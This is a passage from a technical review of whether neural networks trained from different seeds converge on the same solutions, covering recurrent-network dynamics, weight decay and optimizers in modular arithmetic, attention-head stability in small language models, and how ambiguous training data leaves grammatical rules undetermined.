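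Turner and colleagues also tried a task from the earlier study, in which the network adds up one of two noisy inputs and ignores the other. The runs differed in degree but not in kind. Turner and colleagues conjecture that tasks requiring an informative output at every moment allow less variation than tasks requiring one only at the end. This would also fit the flip-flop task, but neither study varied this property while holding the rest of the task fixed.

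### The contravariance principle

Turner and colleagues thought that making a task more complex might either allow more algorithms or impose more constraints and leave fewer. Cao and Yamins argued for the second possibility in 2024 and named it the *contravariance principle*. As Yamins and Nayebi describe it in *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a harder task has fewer solutions for networks of a fixed size, and any two of those solutions are more likely to resemble each other.

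When a harder task consists of an easier one plus an extra requirement, every network that solves the harder task also solves the easier one. The extra requirement can therefore shrink the set of solutions but can't enlarge it. It's less clear whether the set also shrinks for tasks that are harder in some other way.

Reducing the number of possible solutions doesn't necessarily make runs more likely to match. Suppose 90% of runs learn solution X, 5% learn Y and 5% learn Z. Two runs then match about 82% of the time. If a new requirement rules out X and the runs split evenly between Y and Z, two runs match only half the time.

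Yamins and Nayebi replace the informal argument with theorems about layered networks. They call two layers *weakly aligned* if an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a shift, turns one network's activity into the other's. Layers are *strongly aligned* if individual units match, apart from their order and scale. To measure a task's difficulty at a given layer, they count the units whose nonlinearity the task really needs. If every network of a certain design needs at least $m$ such units to reach a given loss, and the layer has $d$ units, then

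$$\text{share of matched units}\ \ge\ \frac{m}{d},$$

provided that the two networks are weakly aligned at this layer and the next. A task that needs 80 of a layer's 100 units would therefore force at least 80% of them to match.

The proviso matters because a task can use every available unit and still have two quite different solutions. The XOR task needs two hidden ReLU units, and networks A and B from the first section have exactly two, so the bound would be 100%. But A and B aren't weakly aligned, because only B's hidden activity distinguishes (0, 0) from (1, 1), and no map can recover that difference from A's.

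A second theorem removes the need to assume weak alignment in the hidden layers. If two networks are *minimal*, meaning they have no redundant units, and are weakly aligned at a late layer, their units also match in earlier layers, except for a set of weights with zero volume. XOR's four inputs are too few to identify what each unit computes, which is why A and B can both solve it.

Yamins and Nayebi assume that real networks are close to minimal and that training doesn't lead them to the exceptional weights, and they leave both assumptions to future tests. The first assumption looks doubtful for most experiments on recurrent networks. For example, the largest study of the principle used 128 units for a task on which Turner and colleagues used 20 to 50.

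### Four factors in 3,400 networks

That study is by Huang and colleagues, who trained 3,400 recurrent networks, 50 seeds in each of 68 conditions. They used four tasks:

- the flip-flop;
- *delayed discrimination*, which requires comparing the sizes of two pulses separated by a delay;
- *sine wave generation*, which requires producing a wave of a requested frequency;
- *path integration*, which requires tracking a position from speed and direction.

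For each task, the researchers stopped training each network shortly after it reached the same loss, so differences in accuracy should explain little of the divergence. They then compared the runs at three levels.

For behaviour, they doubled the delay in delayed discrimination and the length of the trial in the other tasks, and took the standard deviation of the 50 networks' errors. For dynamics, they used the distance from Dynamical Similarity Analysis,

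$$d_{\text{dyn}}=\min_{C}\lVert A_1-CA_2C^{-1}\rVert_F,$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the matrices fitted to the two networks' dynamics and $C$ ranges over rotations and reflections. For weights, they looked for the reordering $P$ of one network's units that brought the recurrent weights closest together:

$$d_{\text{weights}}=\min_{P}\lVert W_1-P^\top W_2P\rVert_F.$$

They averaged both distances over all pairs of networks. To estimate how large the dynamical distance would be without any real difference, they also split each network's activity in half and compared the halves. The distances between halves were about a tenth of those between networks, so the runs clearly differed.

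| Factor increased | Behaviour on longer trials | Dynamics | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | more alike | more alike | less alike |
| Strength of feature learning | less alike | more alike | less alike |
| Width, at fixed feature-learning strength | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Low-rank or sparsity penalty | more alike | more alike | more alike |

**Task difficulty.** The main way to make a task harder was to add channels, so that a network had to store more bits or produce more waves at once. In all four tasks, this made the networks' dynamics more alike. In delayed discrimination, lengthening the delay or adding an output for how much the two pulses differed had the same effect. The extra output also gave the networks additional lines of fixed points, which can hold a continuous quantity.

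Adding channels or outputs can only shrink the set of solutions, so these experiments are a fair test of whether a smaller set makes runs more alike. The runs' dynamics did become more alike. The pattern also held in gated recurrent networks, which have a more elaborate architecture, when they generated sine waves, and in standard networks that learned to predict a chaotic system.

**Feature learning.** The networks' weights and tangent kernels also changed more during training on harder tasks, so difficulty might work by pushing networks from the lazy regime into the rich one. Huang and colleagues tested feature learning separately using maximal update parameterization, which controls the strength of feature learning with a single number, γ. Raising γ made the dynamics more alike and the weights less alike, just as harder tasks did.

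Stronger feature learning made behaviour on longer trials less alike, whereas harder tasks made it more alike, so difficulty can't act only by strengthening feature learning. Huang and colleagues suspect that overfitting caused the divergence, because in three of the tasks the average error on longer trials also rose as feature learning got stronger. Runs can evidently become more similar on the inputs they were trained for while they diverge on others.

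**Width.** With γ held constant, wider networks were more alike at all three levels. The same was true under standard scaling, except on the flip-flop task, where the widest networks trained more lazily and their dynamics became less alike.

**Penalties on the weights.** One penalty added the sum of the recurrent matrix's singular values to the loss, which favours *low-rank* matrices that act along only a few directions. The other added the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many of them to zero. Both penalties made runs more alike at every level in all four tasks. Huang and colleagues propose that the penalties prune features not required for the task, which would otherwise vary freely from seed to seed.

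### What the averages can hide

Huang and colleagues conclude that their findings "empirically validate" the contravariance principle. The findings support a version of the principle about average dynamics, but the principle itself is about how many solutions exist, and the study didn't count them.

An average distance can fall without any solution disappearing. If 25 of 50 runs use one algorithm and 25 use another, just over half of all pairs include one run from each group, so bringing the groups closer together lowers the average even if they don't merge. This matters especially for delayed discrimination, because Turner and colleagues had found that some networks store the first pulse in slow or fixed points and others in repeating cycles. Huang and colleagues describe only fixed points for this task and don't report whether longer delays eliminated the cycles. They name tasks with qualitatively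 distinct solutions as a subject for future work.

The dynamical distance may also shrink partly because of how it is calculated. In all four tasks, the distances between halves of a single network's activity tended to be smaller in the hardest version than in the easiest. On the flip-flop, they fell from about 0.012 to about 0.008. These distances are too small to explain the main result if they simply add to the distances between networks, but their drop may be a sign that all distances shrink as tasks get harder.

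The weight results are the hardest to interpret. Tanh units allow sign flips, so a network with 128 of them has 2¹²⁸ equivalent versions, and a distance that corrects only for reordering treats these as different. The distance also grows as the weights grow, and harder tasks moved the weights further from their starting values. Less similar weights therefore don't necessarily mean less similar solutions. Likewise, penalties that shrink the weights would reduce the distance even if the solutions differed as much as before.

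The evidence that wider networks converge is stronger for their dynamics than for their weights. Huang and colleagues divided the weight distance by the number of weights when they compared networks of different sizes, and that ratio falls by roughly half or more between 64 and 256 units even in untrained networks, whose weights are pure noise.

The behavioural measure can also miss differences between networks, because two networks can have the same error for different reasons. On a test where half the answers are +1 and half are −1, a network that always outputs +1 has the same error as one that always outputs −1.

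The four factors also had no uniform effect on *representational* similarity, which Huang and colleagues measured with a method that compares the geometry of activity and ignores the order of the time steps. They argue that this measure is less relevant because recurrent networks compute through their dynamics. Their argument is reasonable and agrees with the earlier finding that networks with different geometry can share a fixed-point graph. Still, the claim that harder tasks make runs converge is true of one internal measure but not of this one.

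Training length and the optimizer also limit the results. Each run stopped three passes after reaching its target loss, but a network's mechanism can keep changing after that. For example, a Pizza-like pattern gradually disappeared from one of Zhong and colleagues' transformers. The main runs also used no weight decay, and adding it might have removed some of the differences over longer training.

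### Solutions that ordinary training misses

Runs can converge because a task has only one good solution, or because training keeps finding the same one among many. Distinguishing between these causes requires searching for solutions that ordinary training doesn't reach, since ordinary runs converge in both cases.

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, studied three tasks: the flip-flop, adding up one of two noisy inputs, and storing an angle. They first trained 40 ordinary networks on each task, with ten seeds at each of four initialization scales. Every network reached the solution already known for its task, which uses fixed points to hold the stored information. *KPFlow* (2025) calls this *dynamic collapse* and traces it to a bottleneck in how gradient descent can change a recurrent network's dynamics.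 The bottleneck appeared at every initialization scale in its experiments.

Qian and Pehlevan then trained new networks with a penalty for resembling the earlier ones. If $X$ is the new network's activity and $Y$ the old network's, the penalty is close to

$$r^2=1-\min_M\frac{\lVert XM-Y\rVert^2}{\lVert Y\rVert^2},$$

the share of the old activity that a linear map can predict from the new. They first removed the part of the activity that produces the output, because two networks that solve the task must agree on that part.

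The penalty depends on how well the new activity predicts the old activity, and the direction matters. If the penalty were on CKA instead, a network could keep a complete copy of the old solution and lower its CKA score by adding a large amount of irrelevant activity, much as the idle units in the XOR example distorted the score. The prediction penalty would still apply to that network because the copy would predict the old activity perfectly.

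The penalized networks solved the tasks with oscillations. In the angle task, ordinary networks hold the angle in a ring of fixed points. The first alternative network had no such ring, and the activity pattern encoding the angle kept rotating. In the flip-flop task, the first alternative had no stable fixed points for the stored outputs. The second had a fixed point for each output, but all were unstable.

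Ordinary networks usually did better under the conditions they were trained for, and the alternatives for the flip-flop made small but visible errors. On harder tests, however, one alternative beat the ordinary networks at adding up very noisy inputs, and another beat them at storing an angle when both the noise and the memory load were high, so these two were not just poor copies of the usual solution. The experiment included only two alternatives per task, so it shows that other solutions exist but not how many.

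A memory task simple enough to analyse on paper gives a better sense of the number. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026), a linear recurrent network receives one number as a pulse and must output it after a delay $\tau$. With input weights $b$, recurrent weights $W$ and output weights $c$, the network succeeds if

$$c^\top e^{(W-I)\tau}\,b=1.$$

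For 100 units, that is one equation in 10,200 unknown weights, so the solutions form an enormous continuous family. The task is also about as easy as a memory task can be. Yet gradient descent runs that start from small weights always converge on essentially the same design, in which one pattern of activity receives the number, holds it and produces the output.

Other designs become better if one cares about something besides small weights. Suppose the goal is to keep total activity low, measured as squared activity added up over time. A single decaying pattern can't get below about 2.7τ. A chain of 100 units, which passes the signal along and amplifies it just before the output is due, needs only about 0.03τ. It pays for this in sensitivity to noise. Qian and Pehlevan prove that

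$$E_x E_q\ge\tau^2,$$

where $E_x$ is the total activity and $E_q$ is how strongly noise in the units affects the output. At an activity of 0.03τ, $E_q$ must be at least about 32τ, compared with τ for the best single pattern. Nonlinear networks trained with a penalty on activity showed the same trade-off. They gave up stable fixed points and used carefully timed bursts of activity instead.

Ordinary runs on this task thus converge more because of what training favours than because of what the task requires. This also weakens inferences about brains from converged networks, because brains may be under more pressure to keep activity low than to keep connections weak.

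Networks trained on the same task can converge on some parts of the solution and differ on others. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 units each to switch between four rhythms on command. Each unit could learn its own time constant, which sets how quickly it responds. Training rewarded the network only for the frequency of its average activity, so individual units could behave in many ways.

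In these networks, the fastest rhythm depended mainly on units with short time constants. When the researchers held the fastest 10% of units at their average activity, the two faster rhythms almost completely disappeared in the typical network. The slowest rhythm had a largely separate pattern of unit participation in nearly all runs. The overlap between the two faster rhythms depended on the seed, with the correlation between units' activity in one rhythm and in the other ranging from 0.46 to 0.92.

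The networks could also switch between rhythms in several ways: by activating different units, by shifting the average activity of the whole network so that it oscillated at another frequency, or by changing the timing of the units so that some oscillations cancelled out. Different runs used different methods for the same pair of rhythms. Part of this variation may come from the learned time constants, because networks with more fast units tended to share fewer of them between the two faster rhythms. That correlation was only 0.45 across 20 networks, so most of the variation remains unexplained.

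## Weight decay and the choice of optimizer

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. In its simplest form it comes from a penalty added to the loss,

$$L(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where the *norm* $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, plain gradient descent removes 0.1% of each weight per step. A weight that does nothing for the training data falls to about 37% of its size after 1,000 steps and to almost nothing after 10,000.

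Weight decay can make runs more alike by shrinking weights that remain from the random start but don't help the network, since these differ from seed to seed. For instance, the weights of the idle units we added to network A in the XOR example would shrink toward zero. The penalty also favors some solutions over others that produce the same output. The tenfold rescaling of A's first unit leaves the output unchanged but raises that unit's sum of squared weights from 3 to about 200. In a two-layer linear network, the lowest-norm solutions can differ by a rotation or reflection of the hidden activity, but not by a stretch or shear.

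Weight decay can't favor one solution over another with the same norm. Renaming the numbers in modular addition only moves weights to different positions, so a network and its renamed copy have the same norm but use different frequencies. Weight decay can therefore make runs converge on the same frequencies only if the best solution uses every frequency.

### When the best solution uses every frequency

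*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that it does for a network with one hidden layer that squares each unit's input instead of applying ReLU. The network's *margin* is the smallest gap, over all inputs, between the score of the correct answer and the highest wrong score. As the penalty on the weights shrinks towards zero, the network with the lowest total loss approaches the largest possible margin for its norm.

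For a prime modulus $p$ and at least $4(p-1)$ hidden units, every active unit in a maximum-margin network has weights of the form

$$u(a)=r\cos(\theta_u+\tfrac{2\pi ka}{p}),\quad v(b)=r\cos(\theta_v+\tfrac{2\pi kb}{p}),\quad w(c)=r\cos(\theta_w+\tfrac{2\pi kc}{p}),$$

with $\theta_u+\theta_v=\theta_w$. Here $u$ and $v$ are the incoming weights for the two inputs, $w$ the outgoing weights, and $k$ the unit's single frequency. Every frequency appears in at least one unit.

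Using all the frequencies helps because it allows a larger margin. Suppose the score for each answer is a sum of waves $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ with a total strength of 1. For a modulus of 59, the average gap between the correct answer's score and a wrong answer's is 59/58, however the strength is divided. The margin is the smallest gap, so it can equal the average only if all the gaps are equal. This requires equal strength at all 29 frequencies. A single frequency gives a margin of only 0.006.

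Under these conditions, runs that reach the best solution agree on the form of their units and on the set of frequencies. They can still differ in the phases and in how many units share each frequency. Real networks fit the theorem in some cases and not in others:

| Network | Modulus | Frequencies used |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, squaring (Morwani and colleagues) | 71 | all 35, almost evenly |
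| One hidden layer, ReLU (Morwani and colleagues) | 71 | all 35, almost evenly |
| One hidden layer, ReLU (He and colleagues) | 23 | all 11 |
| Two hidden layers, ReLU (*Grokking Can Be Steered*) | 31 | about 7 of 15 give 95% of the accuracy |
| Learned embeddings (Ding and colleagues) | 59 | 3 to 5 of 29 |
| Transformer (Chughtai and colleagues) | 113 | 3 or 4 of 56 |

Recurrent networks also use few frequencies. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports six to eight significant ones in every run, whether training used 30% or 70% of the pairs.

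Too few units can explain some of the exceptions. The version of the theorem for general groups requires at least 1,190 units for S5, and Chughtai and colleagues' plain S5 networks had 128. But the network with two hidden layers had 256 units in each, well over the 120 required at a modulus of 31. It trained on only 60% of the pairs, whereas the theorem assumes training on all of them. The theorem also assumes that the run reaches the best solution and that the penalty is vanishingly small, but stronger decay generally left Ding and colleagues' networks with fewer circles.

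The form of the penalty probably matters too. Morwani and colleagues penalized the sum of the units' cubed norms, which He and colleagues call non-standard. In their squaring network, doubling all of a unit's weights multiplies both its contribution and its penalty by eight, so spreading a contribution over many units doesn't increase the total penalty. Ordinary weight decay has the same property in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, where doubling a unit's weights quadruples both its contribution and its squared norm.

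Adding learned embeddings or a second hidden layer breaks the match, because each contribution is then a product of three weights while the penalty still squares them. If $K$ circles share a fixed squared norm equally, their total strength falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$. For a modulus of 59, all 29 frequencies then give a margin of about 1.02/√29 = 0.19, while frequencies 1, 5, 13 and 22 alone give 0.22. This calculation is rough because it treats each circle as a separate chain of weights, but it would explain the drop to a handful of frequencies that puzzled McCracken and colleagues. If it is right, the same weight decay makes shallow networks converge on one set of frequencies but lets the set vary with the seed in deeper ones.

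### Output per unit of norm

Small networks often fit their training examples long before they get new examples right, a delay known as *grokking*. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this delay to two competing circuits. One memorizes the training answers and forms quickly. The other computes the answer and forms slowly, but is more *efficient*, meaning it produces larger scores for the same parameter norm. Once both circuits fit the data, weight decay gradually shifts norm from the memorizing circuit to the more efficient one.

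Memorizing needs a larger weight norm with every extra example, while a general method needs the same norm for any number of examples, so there should be a critical dataset size below which memorizing needs less. Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. The norm needed for a given score rose with dataset size in networks trained on random labels, which can only memorize, but not in networks that had learned the general method.

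They also took networks that had solved the task and continued training them on a small subset of the pairs. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other pairs collapsed. That size was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, as the account predicts, because changing λ scales the penalty on both circuits by the same factor. So the presence of weight decay should affect which circuit the network ends up using, while its strength mainly affects how long that takes.

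Runs should converge on the general method when the dataset is well above the critical size, but they can diverge near it. Varma and colleagues trained ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes slightly above their estimate of the critical size, and at least six of the 200 runs ended with middling accuracy, apparently because they had learned a mixture of the two circuits. The efficiency of both circuits varied a lot between seeds. The researchers suggest that some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others, which is possible for any two sets that aren't renamed copies of each other.

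*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) provides the best recent evidence that weight decay changes the outcome. It trained transformers for 20,000 steps and applied the same total amount of decay either throughout training or within a 5,000-step window. Out-of-distribution accuracy was 15% without decay and 91% with decay throughout. Decay in the first 5,000 steps left accuracy at 15%, but decay in the next 5,000 raised it to 93%. Each condition had only three seeds, but the difference is far larger than the spread between seeds. The result also fits the idea that decay selects among circuits that have already begun to form.

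The evidence on the weight norm itself is weaker. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), all 14 runs with delayed generalization had a lower norm when they generalized than when they memorized, and runs whose norm fell faster generalized sooner. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that, for a given architecture and strong enough decay, runs generalized at almost the same norm even when a change in learning rate altered the time they took sevenfold. But that norm was about 49 with a decay of 3 and about 63 with a decay of 0.3, so there is no universal threshold.

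A falling norm isn't necessary for generalization, either. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites networks that generalized late on modular addition without weight decay while their norm rose. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi obtained the same result in *When Data Falls Short* (2025) with *distillation*, in which a network learns to match the output probabilities of a trained one. Their teacher had learned arithmetic modulo 113, and the student had 20% of the pairs for modulus 107. With or without weight decay, the student failed to generalize on its own but succeeded with the teacher, and its norm kept rising.

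Singh and colleagues overstate their results when they say their experiments refute the account based on weight decay. Varma and colleagues had already acknowledged that grokking can occur without decay and had proposed that gradient descent itself has a similar effect. Efficiency is output per unit of norm, so the norm can rise under Varma and colleagues' account if the output scores rise too. Distillation also supplies information that ordinary labels don't contain. When Singh and colleagues trained without a teacher on 30% of the pairs, the network generalized with decay but did not generalize within 15,000 iterations without it.

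### Equal norms, different circuits

An *optimizer* is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, one of the most common, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so weights with small gradients still move at a reasonable speed. If weight decay comes from a penalty in the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient by the same estimate, so weights with small gradients decay much faster than the rest. AdamW applies the decay separately and shrinks every weight by the same fraction.

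*Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that networks trained with Adam and a penalty in the loss used about 154 of the 256 units in their first hidden layer, as judged by how evenly the outgoing weights were spread. Giving every unit's gradient the same size before passing it to Adam raised the number to 254. Both kinds of network computed their answers with waves in a + b − c. Their norms were 26.1 and 26.7 and their average margins 5.0 and 5.2, so the two circuits were almost equally efficient, and the optimizer determined which one formed. Rescaling only the decay, unit by unit, had the same effect as rescaling the gradients. A unit apparently stays in use if its gradient is large compared with its decay.

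Equalizing the gradients also made the first hidden layers of different runs more similar. CKA between two seeds averaged 0.74, compared with 0.57 for ordinary Adam. The outputs depended less on the learning rule. Scores from two seeds of ordinary Adam had a correlation of 0.45, and scores from networks trained with different rules had correlations of 0.43 to 0.47, so changing the rule made about as much difference as changing the seed.

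Other learning rules prevented the general method from forming at all. Networks trained with sign-SGD, which passes only the sign of each gradient entry to Adam, fitted their training pairs but stayed near zero accuracy on the rest for 15,000 passes through the data. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that researchers should choose optimizers for the kind of solution they lead to as well as for speed.

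### Matching attention heads across 1,210 language models

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of weight decay in language models. They trained small GPT-type models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these combined 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 attention heads per layer, with or without feedforward layers, and with Adam or AdamW. The other two were 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small, one for each optimizer. They trained each of the smaller configurations 50 times on 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and each 12-layer one 5 times on 9 billion tokens from a different dataset.

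To find out whether a head in one run has a counterpart in another, Bali and colleagues compared *attention patterns*. A pattern is a table of how much weight the head gives to each earlier token when it processes each token of a text. The score takes four steps:

1. Run both models on the same 100 prompts, and measure the cosine similarity between the head's pattern and that of one head in the same layer of the other model.
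2. Average that similarity over the prompts.
3. Repeat this for every head in that layer of the other model, and keep the highest average.
4. Average the result over all the other runs.

In symbols, the *stability* of head $h$ in run $m$ is

$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\ne m}\ \max_{h'}\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\!\big(A^m_h(p),\,A^n_{h'}(p)\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of runs, $P$ the set of prompts and $A$ an attention pattern. The order of the heads doesn't matter, and two heads may share the same best match.

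Heads in the middle layers were the hardest to match. In one model with 8 layers and 8 heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers grew as models got deeper. It was largest in the models with 8 and 12 layers, where the least stable layer was roughly 40% to 80% of the way through. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still had their best match at a similar depth, although middle-layer heads more often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

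Part of the dip in stability in the middle layers may come from how the score works. Middle-layer heads were also the least similar to other heads in their own layer. When all the heads in a layer have nearly the same pattern, any head matches any other, so a high score doesn't show that each run learned the same set of distinct heads. Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words. Bali and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of interactions in longer texts, but the score may also contribute. The first token can attend only to itself, so every pair of heads agrees on the first row of the attention pattern, which is a fifth of the rows for a five-token prompt and a fiftieth for a fifty-token one.

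Bali and colleagues measured how much each head mattered by setting its output to zero and recording the rise in *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In later layers, heads with low stability tended to matter more than their neighbours. The correlations within single layers were small and noisy, but the trend is a problem for interpretability because some of the heads most worth explaining may be the hardest to find in another run.

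The *residual stream*, the running total that every layer adds its output to and later layers read from, was steadier between runs. Bali and colleagues compared it using a version of CKA and found higher scores than for the heads. The two scores have different scales, so the size of the difference means little, but different heads could plausibly add up to similar totals.

### Does weight decay make the heads agree?

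The Adam runs had no weight decay, and the AdamW runs had a decay of 0.1. Stability was clearly higher with AdamW in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the attention-only models, but only slightly higher in the 2- and 4-layer models with feedforward layers. Perplexity was nearly the same with either optimizer, so the more stable models weren't noticeably worse at predicting text.

Without decay, Adam and AdamW are the same procedure, so the comparison for models with 2 to 8 layers, which also shared a learning rate, tested weight decay rather than the choice of optimizer. It used 50 seeds per configuration and is good evidence that a decay of 0.1 raises the matching score. The 12-layer comparison is weaker evidence, because the AdamW runs also had twice the learning rate and there were only five runs of each kind. Bali and colleagues didn't sweep the decay strength, the learning rate or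 other settings, so it is unclear how far the effect extends.

They propose that weight growth makes heads unstable and that weight decay limits this growth. Layers with larger query weights did tend to be less stable. In the 18 configurations with at least four layers, the correlation between query weight size and stability ranged from −0.03 to −0.96, with a median of about −0.69. (In two-layer models it can only be 1 or −1, because two points always lie on a line.) But these correlations compare layers within a model, and middle layers may have both larger weights and less stable heads for some other reason. The size of the query weights is also hard to interpret on its own, because the key weights can offset it. AdamW did reduce the size of the heads' outputs, but it would do so whether or not smaller outputs caused the higher stability.

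*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that weight decay also lowers the rank of attention matrices, and in Huang and colleagues' recurrent networks a low-rank penalty made runs more alike. Weight decay could also raise the similarity score by shrinking the query and key weights, which makes attention more even. Suppose two heads each attend most to a different one of three tokens. If each head puts all its attention on that token, their similarity is 0. If each puts 0.4 on it and 0.3 on each of the other two, their similarity is 0.97, although they still attend most to different tokens. Bali and colleagues don't report how sharp the attention patterns were. Repeating their comparison with patterns matched for sharpness would test this explanation.

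Even identical attention patterns wouldn't show that two runs use the same algorithm. The pattern determines where a head reads from, while other matrices determine what it copies and where it writes the result. In an extreme case, Zhong and colleagues' Model A, attention is fixed, so any two runs would have a stability of exactly 1 even if they had learned entirely different frequencies.

The optimizer had no major effect on the similarity of the residual stream, so weight decay made the heads' attention patterns more alike without making the layers' combined output noticeably more alike. The residual stream may already have been too similar to become much more so, or CKA may have missed small but important differences.

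## Data diversity: when the training data leave two rules open

Weight decay favours some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. The data determine how many such solutions there are. A standard example comes from English grammar. To turn a statement into a yes/no question, a speaker moves an auxiliary verb such as "does" to the front, so "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules give this answer. The *linear* rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The *hierarchical* rule, which is the correct one, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. They disagree about "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move":

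| Rule | Resulting question |
|---|---|
| Linear | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? |
| Hierarchical | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

If every question in the training data resembles the one about the dogs, a network can answer all of them with either rule. The data *underdetermine* the rule, so which one the network learns depends on something else, such as the architecture, the seed or the rest of the training data.

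### Learning about questions from statements

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained six-layer transformers from scratch on artificial English with a 72-word vocabulary, using 50 seeds for each version of the data. Every training question fitted both rules. The data also included a second task, in which the network only had to repeat a statement, and the researchers varied those statements between versions.

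Some were *right-branching*, like the one about the dogs, with the extra clause at the end. Others were *center-embedded*, like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where a clause separates the subject from its verb. The network can usually match verb to subject in a right-branching statement by looking at neighbouring words, but in a center-embedded one it has to keep track of the subject across the intervening clause. Qin and colleagues call data with more center-embedded sentences more *complex*.

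Every network scored 100% on new questions that fitted both rules. Tests on sentences where the rules disagree showed that none of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule when trained without center-embedded statements. When all the copied statements were center-embedded, the networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.

Repeating a statement provides no direct evidence about how to turn it into a question, so the linear rule still fitted every training question. The center-embedded statements made the network more likely to learn the hierarchical rule, but they did not rule out the linear one. One plausible reason is that the network already needs the sentence structure for copying and can reuse it to form questions.

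The second experiment used *tense inflection*, where the network changes a verb from past to present. "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" should end in "smiles", because the subject is one zebra, but a network that matches the verb to the nearest noun will write "smile". Qin and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on ambiguous sentences and varied the share of center-embedded sentences from 5% to 95%. At 5%, most seeds scored below chance on right-branching test sentences. By 50%, most seeds succeeded on both kinds of test sentence.

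### Runs that settle on a rule

Qin and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of copied statement in five proportions, from entirely center-embedded to 99% right-branching. Training on mostly right-branching data led to the linear rule, and even replacing 1% of the center-embedded statements with right-branching ones made the hierarchical rule noticeably less likely. With 10% right-branching statements, some runs learned the hierarchical rule and others learned the linear rule.

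Many runs didn't settle at all. Their accuracy on the out-of-distribution test kept swinging up and down, although their accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect. Qin and colleagues measured this with *total variation*, the average change in test accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left|\mathrm{Acc}_t-\mathrm{Acc}_{t-1}\right|.$$

Training lasted 300,000 steps, with about 150 checkpoints. Total variation is about 0.007 for a run that switches once from 0% to 100% and stays there, and 0.3 for a run that typically moves by 30 percentage points between checkpoints.

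In these mixtures, all the stable runs ended at about 0% or 100%, meaning they followed one rule, and none settled at an intermediate value such as 60%. Less stable runs tended to end further from both extremes, but this is less informative because a run that keeps swinging between rules will often stop somewhere in the middle. Two unstable seeds may therefore differ at the end of training mainly because training stopped at different points in their swings.

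Individual runs were least stable on the balanced mixtures and more stable when one kind of statement dominated. But Qin and colleagues also varied the diversity of the statements and found that a run can be stable without learning a general rule. They measured diversity as the number of distinct syntax trees, so two sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words count once. Each training set still had 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements.

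| Copied statements | What the runs learned |
|---|---|
| Only right-branching | Neither rule reliably |
| 99% right-branching, 1% center-embedded | Usually the linear rule |
| 90% center-embedded, 10% right-branching | One rule or the other, with many unstable runs |
| Only center-embedded, fewer than 5 syntax trees | Memorized sentence structures |
| Only center-embedded, 5 to 20 syntax trees | Unstable, with results that varied by seed |
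| Only center-embedded, at least 50 syntax trees | Usually the hierarchical rule |

Networks trained on data with a single syntax tree applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen and to similar ones, but their accuracy fell to about 25%, roughly chance, on very different structures. These runs were stable even though the networks had not learned a general rule. The same three stages appeared when 99% of the statements were right-branching and the researchers varied only the remaining 1%, except that the most diverse data then led to the linear rule.

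The first row of the table conflicts with the claim in the paper's main discussion that networks trained without center-embedded sentences fall back on the linear rule. According to an appendix, these networks scored around 25%, whereas the linear rule would have given 0%. Adding 1% of center-embedded statements lowered their score to 0%, so the networks needed a few center-embedded sentences even to learn the linear rule consistently.

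### The same problem in ordinary text

Training data can be ambiguous without being designed that way. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT 100 times on ordinary English sentence pairs, few of which contradicted the shortcut of comparing words and ignoring their order. On the standard test, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. Two runs with the same accuracy but independent errors would have agreed on about 72%. There were 526 examples, out of 9,815, that all 100 runs got wrong.

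The diagnostic test contained 30 kinds of sentence pair. Every run did well where the shortcut gives the right answer. Where it fails, the runs diverged on some constructions and converged on the wrong answer for others. For example, "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" doesn't imply "The doctors saw the manager", and accuracy on such pairs ranged from 4% to 76%. "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't imply "The senators helped the managers", and every run scored between 0% and 4% on passives like this.

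McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many places with equally low loss, so small differences in the starting weights or the order of examples determine which one a run reaches. Later evidence suggests that the solutions fall into separate kinds. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* reports that grouping the 100 runs by their score on word-overlap pairs gives almost the same two groups as grouping them by whether a path of low loss connects them. As remedies, McCoy and colleagues propose architectures with stronger built-in preferences and training data that cover more constructions.

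### Two clusters of runs

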